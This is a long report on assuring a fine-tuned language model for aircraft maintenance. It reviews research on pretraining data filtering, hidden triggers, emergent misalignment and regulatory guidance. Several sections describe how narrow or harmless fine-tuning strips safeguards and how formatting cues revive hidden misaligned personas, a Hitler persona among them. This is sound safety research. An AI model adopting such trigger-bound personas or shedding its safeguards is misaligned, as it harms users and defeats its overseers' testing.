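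Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents. With medical tokens filtered out, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) scored close to chance on medical exam questions and kept its abilities in most other subjects. A model trained on unfiltered data could have predicted medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the pretraining computation. To match a model trained with document filtering, it would have needed about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

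They also compared filtering with unlearning. An adversary needed 13 times fewer tokens to restore medical ability in the unlearned model than in the token-filtered one. Unlearning also lost its advantage faster as the models grew, which is a bad sign for using it on a much larger base model.

Filtering has limits even for knowledge, because the input can supply what the training data left out. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. This matters for version B if the department connects it to a search tool, because a base model that had never seen another aircraft's manual could still quote one that the tool retrieved by mistake.

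### Why safe data alone made a model less safe

Filtering works less well on dispositions. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for safety and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training, fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, and measured how often attempts to get a harmful response succeeded.

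| Pretraining data | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten to explain its context and risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why some behaviour is harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags on unsafe text that help to steer the output | 8.4% |

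Using only the safest text made the model worse, raising the figure by five percentage points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never met harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. The result comes from small models, and a larger one might behave differently. But each kind of added material brought the figure down, which supports their view that a model needs to see the right examples and not only avoid the wrong ones.

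O'Brien and colleagues propose a hypothesis to reconcile this with their own success. Specific knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them cannot reconstruct it. A disposition such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from text that no filter would remove. Rathi and Radford's results are compatible with this hypothesis, because their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model did. To do that, the models only needed to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. They were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so an integrator could not have trained them to refuse questions on one branch and answer those on another.

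The same distinction applies to maintenance. If a provider removed every manual for an aircraft from the training data, the model would probably be unable to reproduce that aircraft's procedures. But removing every text in which somebody dismisses a warning light would not necessarily teach the model to take warning lights seriously. It would need examples of people doing so, which the department's reports may supply.

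When Maini and colleagues tagged unsafe text during pretraining, about 8% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 30% when they added the tags only in fine-tuning. An integrator can use only the fine-tuning method.

### Who can claim that something is absent

Suppose the department wants to write in its assurance case that version B contains no procedures for aircraft outside the airline's fleet. The fine-tuning data cannot support this claim because they don't show what the model had learned before the department fine-tuned it. Good test results cannot support it either. If version B gave no such procedure in 3,000 test questions, the department could be 95% confident that it gives one for fewer than 0.1% of similar questions. This is useful evidence about how often the fault occurs, but the model with the hidden plot twists would have passed a similar test.

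A provider can do better, because it can search the pretraining data, remove what it finds and record the results. It can also use methods that have to begin in pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes one that confines knowledge of a chosen subject to a particular set of weights during training, so the provider can delete them afterwards. This may work better than filtering when some documents are mislabelled.

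Even a provider's claim about its pretraining data leaves gaps. A filter that finds 99% of a million relevant documents misses 10,000. Models can also gain capabilities from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short passages in English documents, which an inventory of English documents would not have predicted.

Hidden triggers are even harder to rule out. A topic filter is unlikely to catch a corrupted document on an innocent topic. If 250 documents out of 500 million were corrupted, reviewers would have to read about 6 million at random for a 95% chance of encountering one. A provider can record where each document came from and exclude doubtful sources, but it cannot guarantee that no trigger exists.

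Providers have published little that an integrator could use. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers of leading models mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information as removed, and filters tailored to individual harms as planned. An integrator can see from this which categories the provider considered. To support a claim that any of them is absent, the integrator would also need to know how many relevant documents the filter missed in a labelled sample and how quickly the finished model relearned the material.

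Interest in filtering continues, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the fragility of safety fine-tuning as a reason to prevent dangerous capabilities from forming. But the controlled experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest model in the filtering experiments had 6.9 billion. The leading commercial models are much larger, and only their providers could repeat the filtering experiments on them.

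An integrator with access to the weights can run a relearning test itself. The department could copy version B, train the copy on a few pages from another aircraft's manual, and see how soon it produces the rest. If the copy correctly produces pages that were not in that training text, version B already had the capability. A slow result is harder to interpret, because the department needs to know how slowly a model without the capability would learn. Jain and colleagues had a control model that had never been trained on a twist, and O'Brien and colleagues had filtered and unfiltered models that were otherwise alike. The department has no such control, and only someone who can pretrain a model without the manuals could make one.

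## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour outside its subject

The last premise of the department's argument is that fine-tuning does not change the model's behaviour on other subjects in harmful ways. Even if the base model behaves well, the integrator's own training can damage that behaviour. The premise is easy to satisfy for version A, which can only return one of four classes, but much harder for version B, because mechanics can type any question into it.

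### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can have very broad effects on its behaviour. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's function also lets every user of the computer alter the copy. The effects were strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, according to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

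The researchers then asked questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% to a wider set of 48. The models praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples.

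*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on two control data sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it with a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

The teaching control matters to the department because the assistant's answers are the same in the harmful and harmless data, so a security scanner that checked only the code would find the same flaws in both. The department's reviewers also check content when they judge whether each piece of advice is correct. Suppose an engineer inspected a worn cable, found it within limits and told the mechanic to leave it until the next scheduled check. If the archive contains the advice but not the inspection, the engineer appears to dismiss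 a worn cable without looking at it. A reviewer who remembers the case would approve the advice, but the model learns only from the text. Nobody has tested whether maintenance records can cause emergent misalignment in this way.

Later experiments complicate the result of the teaching control, because they show that stating a good purpose does not reliably make flawed examples safe. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data and got almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they put the questions inside a request for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. In Nadaf's experiments with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the teaching data led to misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than the unexplained insecure code did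 (1.8% to 5.2%).

The effect also occurs with data that look much more like version B's. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice respectively, with 168 questions on other subjects. They gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the base model already represents different kinds of speaker, and that training on bad examples makes it use the representation of a reckless one. Nadaf looked for this representation in a model before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing a dangerously reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. Because the answers were identical, the differences in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker.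 Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in much the same few directions.

Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions, this replaces each activation vector *h* with

*h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

Removing the directions reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

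These are large effects, but the treated model also failed to learn the intended bad advice, and its adherence to the narrow task fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's capacity to represent any character, which would make the absence of a bad one less surprising. All the measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

A second explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the provider's safety training and brings back the pretrained model's behaviour, which would fit the wrapper finding. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the provider's aligned model, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. Giordani measured the probability each version assigned to a harmful answer to a question about what it would wish for. The probability was similarly high for the pretrained and insecure-code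 versions, and much lower for the aligned version. In the deeper layers, the insecure-code version's activations had also moved back towards those of the pretrained model.

Erosion may contribute to this pattern, but most of it must come from something else. If erosion were the whole explanation, the questions that drew the worst answers from the pretrained model should also do so after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared answers before and after fine-tuning, question by question. The average correlation on their two larger question sets was about 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

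Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalization, in which a model behaves most like its training examples on inputs that resemble them. They measured resemblance inside the base model, before any harmful training. If *h*(*x*) is the base model's internal description of a question and *m* is the average description of the training prompts, the distance is

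*d*(*x*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), *m*)

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The researchers calculated this distance for 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so closer questions tended to get worse answers. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because the researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best correlation.

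Changing the format of the data without changing the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as functions in a program, reduced the misalignment by 52.5% on average. Version B's examples already present a problem followed by advice, which was the format that produced more misalignment.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a single evil persona. When they instructed the original models to behave maliciously, the answers were harmful but had no consistent relation to distance. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the direction extracted from the medical model itself lowered the rate to 1.3%.

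This conflicts less with Nadaf's results than it seems to. Nadaf compared three published misaligned models, all trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on advice, and the differences they found were between models trained on data in different formats. A shared representation of a reckless adviser could exist without being involved in every case. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes related work arguing that broad misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and fits the training data better. That would help explain why a model learns to be reckless in general when the examples only require it to be reckless about medicine.

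On any of these accounts, the outcome depends on the data and on a property of the base model: how it represents speakers, how robust the provider's safety training is, or which questions the model treats as similar to a defect report. The department can't determine any of these properties from its 24,000 reports.

### Behaviour the base model already had

A harmful answer from a fine-tuned model is not proof that fine-tuning caused it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark to separate the two. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested each model before and after. The 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. For each data set, they excluded test items on the same subject. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour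 before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

A model that deceived in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 76% afterwards would have a shift of 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. A tester who examined only the fine-tuned model would see 76% and might attribute all of it to the fine-tuning data. This concern is realistic because the base models deceived in 46% to 70% of cases on this test.

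| Base model | Average shift over eight behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The same 13 data sets therefore badly damaged one model and barely affected another, and the damage had no clear relation to model size. The strong claim requires that the choice of base model not matter for safety, so this table is direct evidence against it in the case of flawed data.

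Some of the differences may come from the training method. Domingues and colleagues used low-rank adapters, which reached the attention parts of only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B, and they suggest this may be why the model barely changed. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so lower competence could explain part of its shift. The researchers also trained each combination only once and used language models for the scoring.

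The benchmark also shows that a short test can miss large parts of a change in behaviour. On average across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on a set of flawed mathematics answers also produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but it shifted deception by 0.31. If the department tested version B with those questions alone, a perfect score would leave many possible changes untested.

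### Whether careful curation avoids the problem

The department could object that these researchers deliberately filled their data with bad examples, whereas its own engineers spent months removing them. Good evidence supports this objection. For 12 of the 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and the average shift was close to zero. Nadaf trained a model on harmless examples from four subjects and found that 1.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 26.9% after training on harmful examples from four subjects. In these experiments, emergent misalignment was rare after training on good data, whichever base model the researchers used.

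It is hard to know whether the data are good enough. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a public forum and fine-tuned models on the answers that readers had voted highest. Even these answers caused some broad misalignment, although the lowest-rated answers caused more. Data can also cause misalignment without harmful intent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems makes a model more inclined to behave in an "evil" way. A mistaken label in the department's archive is more like one of these invalid solutions than like deliberately dangerous advice.

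Those data sets contained far more errors than the department would tolerate. If 1% of its labels are wrong at random, nothing in these experiments suggests that version B would turn malicious. Errors that share a recognisable feature are more worrying, even for a classifier like version A. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. In the test, the classifier mistook 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch for a 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the error rate rose to 60.5%.

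A small regression explains how correct examples can make matters worse. Let *a* be the part of the faulty behaviour that the model attributes to the task and *b* the part it attributes to the distinguishing feature. The faulty examples contain both, so they only establish that

*a* + *b* = 1

When every fine-tuning example shows the fault in the same task and with the same feature, the model tends to learn to associate the fault with the task, so the fault seldom appears in other tasks. Adding correct examples of that task without the feature shows that the task contributes nothing to the fault (*a* = 0), so the feature must account for all of it (*b* = 1). The model then produces the fault wherever the feature appears, including in other tasks.

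The maintenance base that underrated slow hydraulic leaks could have the same effect. If its reports have a recognisable style, version A would learn to associate that style with low urgency, because the hydraulic reports from the other bases are labelled correctly. It might then underrate a fuel leak reported from the same base, even if every fuel report in the archive has the right label. The department should therefore count version A's mistakes separately for each base.

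### Safeguards lost to harmless data

Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied this increased compliance in Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the providers' usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 judge how harmful each reply was.

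Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, and the model then responded to nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no harmful content, which taught the model to put obedience first, had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened the safeguards, though less than the harmful examples did. The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten part of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it.

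*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to degrade a model's safety severely, and notes that a filter for toxic content cannot catch such examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety in models that take sound as input, and finds that the vulnerability depends on the audio encoder.

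The good-answer controls in the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues did not show a comparable loss. The benchmark used newer models and fairly light training, with one pass through the data and a small learning rate. Its control data also paired the prompts from the harmful data with aligned responses, whereas Alpaca and Dolly teach general helpfulness. These differences may explain the discrepancy, but no experiment has isolated them.

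The safeguards that matter to the airline are ordinary ones, such as admitting ignorance or declining to explain how to silence a warning so that an aircraft can leave on time. Few mechanics will ask version B how to make a weapon. An engineer answers the question directly in all 24,000 examples, so they do nothing to maintain the base model's caution, though they don't contradict it. The department can add examples in which the right answer is to refuse or to refer the mechanic to a specialist, and test for these safeguards before and after fine-tuning.

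It could also remove the examples most likely to weaken the safeguards, which is the purpose of *DataShield*, but it would have to repeat the screening whenever it changed its base model.

### Accurate facts that change a model's character

Late in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on even true and innocuous answers can change a model's behaviour widely. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on exchanges in which the user asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that people no longer use. The model then behaved in many other contexts as though it were living in the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. When Clarke and colleagues trained two smaller models on 600 old names alone, at most 10% of answers had a 19th-century character. Adding modern bird names, under different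 user names, raised the figure above 70%.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a second experiment with a more serious result. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with individually harmless answers that match the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 shared an unusual formatting instruction, and they made up about 3% of the data, alongside 3,000 ordinary examples. When prompts used the same formatting, the fine-tuned model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the misalignment questions were misaligned. It behaved normally without the formatting.

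A reviewer who approves examples one at a time cannot detect this, because the information is in the combination of examples. The department's archive could also contain such information about its authors. Suppose most of its advice on hydraulic pumps predates the manufacturer's tighter inspection limits and uses part names that the manufacturer has since replaced. Although each piece of advice was correct when the engineer wrote it, the model might learn to advise like an engineer of that period and apply the older standards to newer equipment. This is speculation, but the department can easily check for it by grouping the examples by author, date and aircraft type and looking for what each group has in common besides its subject.

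### Predicting the effect before deployment

An integrator would like to know which questions are at risk before mechanics ask them. The distance measure from Li and colleagues needs only the base model and the training prompts, so the department could use it to rank likely questions and test the closest ones first. But the researchers validated it on models trained on harmful data. A question close to the defect reports is more exposed to whatever version B learns from them, and the distance does not measure whether the effect is good or bad. The measure also failed to predict how answers changed when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random text to the end.

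Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that uses the base model's activations for a question to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer will be. It explained only 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, though that is well above chance. To fit such a model, the department would first have to fine-tune version B and score some of its answers. The method could therefore help the department decide what else to test before deployment, but not whether to approve a data set before training.

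Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly regular relation between behaviour inside and outside the training subject. They fine-tuned five models on examples of unsafe advice or excessive flattery. If *p*(in) is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and *p*(out) the rate on another subject, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(*p*(out)) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*(in))

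Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a normal curve, and α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. With α = −1 and β = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers to half the questions in its own subject would give them to about 16% of questions in the other. Reducing the first rate to 5% would reduce the second to about 2%.

The same line fitted different models and training settings well. When the researchers used it to predict results for a model left out of the fit, it typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. Version B's most likely fault is overconfidence. The department could measure how often Version B gives overconfident advice about defects and use a similar line to estimate the rate for questions about chemical spills. But the department would first need data from other fine-tuned models to find α and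 β, and nobody has shown that overconfidence follows such a line.

Developers can use persona vectors to screen fine-tuning data. The developer describes a trait in words, then instructs the model to show it in some responses and avoid it in others. The average difference in activations between the two sets of responses is the vector for that trait. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, how far fine-tuning shifts a model along such a vector correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model later shows. Developers can therefore flag suspicious data sets by projecting the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning. This could catch data that look harmless to a person, such as the invalid mathematics solutions.

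The department would have to measure how many harmful data sets a screen misses and how many good ones it rejects for its own base model, because neither figure can be worked out from a strong correlation. The screen can also find only traits that somebody thought to describe, and few people would have thought to test for a 19th-century persona. One model's misalignment direction failed to work in another, which is a further reason not to reuse vectors extracted under different conditions.

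### Preventing it, and what prevention can hide

Mixing the flawed examples with ordinary ones works well on standard tests, but misalignment can still appear under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and general conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the usual questions were misaligned. Far more were misaligned when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. They call this conditional misalignment, and they also found it with several other methods of prevention.

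| Method | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% general conversation | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 general conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Hitler facts with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

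Later training on general conversations came closest to removing the problem. Mixing all the data together left a large hidden effect, perhaps because clean examples can help a model associate a fault with its cue, as the regression from Clarke and colleagues suggests. The cue does not have to be technical. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

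An inoculation prompt is an instruction that explains or requests the unwanted behaviour during training, and that the developer leaves out once the model is in use. Developers hope the model will link the behaviour to the instruction instead of adopting it generally. For the Hitler facts, Dubiński and colleagues used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without any instruction, nine out of ten models almost never called themselves Hitler. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some models. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona more reliably, and it returned only with instructions very close to that prompt's wording.

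Inoculation may work better when the model itself wrote the training answers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, then tested with the same instruction used in training. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under two similarly worded instructions, one asking for obvious answers and the other for right answers. Version B learns from answers that engineers wrote, so it would not have this advantage.

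The department could still adapt the idea by adding a line to each training example saying that the engineer had inspected the aircraft before replying, which would explain the short, confident advice. It would leave the line out in service, hoping that version B would then be more cautious. But version B might become overconfident again if a mechanic mentions that an engineer has already looked at the aircraft, so the department would have to test such messages.

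Another option is to train only some of the model's layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that when they trained only the last few, the model still learned to give unsafe medical advice, but the behaviour spread less to other subjects. For questions about home repairs, the slope β was 0.37 when they trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three. Restricting the rank of an adapter or penalising large weights made much less difference. Flattery, however, spread almost completely whether they trained the first layers or the last. If overconfidence spreads like flattery, this method would not help version B.

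Acting directly on a persona vector can make misalignment worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the model does not need to move in that direction to fit the data. In an experiment Nadaf cites, doing the opposite and steering a model away from the misaligned persona during training raised its misalignment from 24% to 51%. All three of Nadaf's attempts to edit the weights after training failed. Removing the persona directions from a finished model's activations eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers.

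Since none of these methods guarantees a result, the department has to test the finished version B against the base model on questions outside maintenance. It should ask each question twice, once plainly and once in the style of a defect report, with an aircraft type, a part number and the usual abbreviations. At the 0.41% rate of misaligned answers that remained after 10,000 general conversations, the department would still need about 730 answers, all to questions containing the right cue, for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one.

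## What aviation, medical-device and EU rules ask about the base model

Regulators have to decide what evidence to accept from a company that cannot show them the pretraining data. No regulator discussed here accepts that good fine-tuning data can serve every purpose in an assurance argument that training data serve for a model trained from scratch. European aviation guidance comes closest, because its data objectives cover only the data that the integrator assembles. Draft US guidance on medical devices recommends that manufacturers name the pretraining data, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose some information about them. Much of this guidance and law is not binding or does not apply yet.

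### Aviation: whose data the objectives cover

If the airline is European, its maintenance department has to look to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In March 2024 EASA published the second issue of its *Concept Paper*, which covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The paper shows applicants what EASA is likely to expect, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, but it is not law. It is mostly a list of numbered objectives, and one section explains how they apply to reused models.

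Fine-tuning falls under what EASA calls transfer learning, and the data objectives apply to the applicant's "additional training data". The department would have to collect reports that fit the operating domain (DM-01), check the labels against its own quality requirements (DM-02), and document how it cleans and prepares the reports (DM-03 and DM-04). It would also have to turn the reports into features that suit the learning method (DM-05), split them into independent training, validation and test sets (DM-06), and verify the data throughout (DM-07). To assess whether the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each, much as the department did with its 240 combinations.

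EASA allows for a possible exemption from DM-05 but doesn't say why. The reason is probably that the base model already converts raw input into features, so the integrator doesn't have to design any. But the integrator still inherits those features, and the exemption would excuse it from documenting them.

The section on reuse does not call for the original training data, whether or not the applicant fine-tunes the model. It treats the two cases differently in other ways.

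| | Unchanged off-the-shelf model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Data that must meet the data objectives | Test set only | Training, validation and test sets assembled by the applicant |
| The 15 main objectives for training and testing the model | Seven can rest on the supplier's documentation, if it is good enough | All 15 apply to the applicant's own process |
| Explaining the model to engineers | Partly from the supplier's documentation | Partly from what is known about the base model, with additions for the new one |
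| Original training data | Not requested | Not requested |

As a result, an applicant that uses a model unchanged needs documentation of how the supplier trained it, and has to meet the seven objectives itself if that documentation is inadequate. If it instead fine-tunes the model, even for an afternoon, it can produce its own records for all 15, but those records may contain nothing about the months of pretraining. A lenient reader could conclude that fine-tuning removes the need to document pretraining, which is close to the strong claim.

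EASA probably did not intend this. Its description of transfer learning fits image models, in which the early layers detect edges and colours and the applicant usually freezes them while the final layers learn the task. That description is reasonable for a system that finds damage in X-ray images, one of EASA's own maintenance examples, because a layer that detects edges is unlikely to encode a judgement about which defects are minor. A language model's early and middle layers do much more than detect simple features, and freezing them preserves whatever faults they have.

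### The three objectives for reused models

Three further objectives concern the base model. RU-01 requires the applicant to carry out an impact assessment before building a trained model into its system. The applicant compares the model's old and new intended behaviours, operating domains and performance requirements. It also considers licensing, the required development level, and whether adequate technical documentation is available.

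The stop-sign engineers could do this for their truck network, since both vehicles read road signs through a camera. The department would struggle with most of it, because its base model has no stated operating domain to compare with aircraft defects and its provider did not follow an aviation development process. EASA gives "equivalent documentation" for the required assurance level as an example of what would be adequate. An official who took that literally could expect records of the pretraining data, and a model card would then fall far short. So if EASA did ask about pretraining, it would most likely do so under RU-01.

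EASA is more lenient with models that have already been through an aviation approval. An applicant that moves an approved function from one airport to another can take credit for records from the earlier project. If the new use requires a higher development level, the applicant may use reverse engineering to produce records that are missing or inadequate. Neither allowance helps the department, because no earlier aviation project covered the pretraining and nobody can reconstruct trillions of words of pretraining text from a model's weights.

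RU-02 requires a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the system's requirements. For this analysis, the department could train a linear probe on the base model's internal representations to distinguish between reports in 200 pairs that differ only in the word "not". If the probe failed, the department would know before fine-tuning that a new output layer alone would not be enough. This would test part of the second premise, that the fine-tuning data determine behaviour on the intended task.

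RU-03 is the objective closest to the third premise, that whatever else pretraining left behind is gone or cannot become active. It requires the applicant to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. EASA gives the example of a complex model from which the applicant uses only a limited set of functions. A vision model that locates objects and estimates their distance may have a separate output branch for each function, so an engineer who needs only the locations can disconnect the distance branch.

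A language model has no such list of functions. Its provider doesn't know everything it can do, and the same weights are used to translate a sentence, recall a repair procedure and judge urgency. An engineer cannot disconnect one of these functions without affecting the others, and the experiments on persistence give little reason to trust that fine-tuning can do so.

Version A can still meet RU-03 if "function" means only something a user can obtain from the product. Suppose its base model has seven billion weights, of which about 524 million are in an output layer that converts 4,096 numbers into scores for 128,000 possible tokens. The department replaces that layer with one that scores four urgency classes and has 16,384 weights. The product then cannot write text, so nobody can obtain a translation or a repair procedure from it, and the department has deactivated the unused functions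 in this sense. The other 6.5 billion weights remain and can still influence the choice of class. A hidden trigger would not count as an unused function, because it works through the four classes that the department needs.

For version B, RU-03 is close to impossible to meet as written. The model produces advice on the airline's own aircraft and advice on somebody else's as text, through the same output layer. The department could block some questions and filter some answers, but it would have to argue that a control outside the model counts as deactivation, and show that the control works. It would also need a list of what to block, which RU-03 assumes an analysis can produce.

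### Where the aviation rules stand

The 2024 paper does not cover Version B, because EASA planned to cover generative AI and large language models in later issues. Version A fits the paper's scope more easily because it is a classifier trained on labelled examples, and EASA mentions language processing as a common use of transfer learning.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the 2024 paper, so the reuse objectives are a natural starting point for binding requirements. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026),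 in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the general requirements to each part of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters, reports that the draft also covers large language models and allows off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. If EASA keeps that approach, whether version B is acceptable will depend more on the consequences of failure than on the pretraining data.

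In a paper for a meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stated that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Pretraining is part of that process, so the statement counts against an assurance case based on fine-tuning data alone. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how applicants selected, labelled and protected their data sets, but these questions do not mention pretraining.

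According to the same paper, a tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that the tool is fit for the job) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an engineer reads every defect report and sets its urgency without relying on version A, the department might avoid most of these questions, though version A would save it little work. If the engineer uses version A to choose which reports to read first, the engineer is relying on its output, and the department would have to qualify version A to a level that matches the risk.

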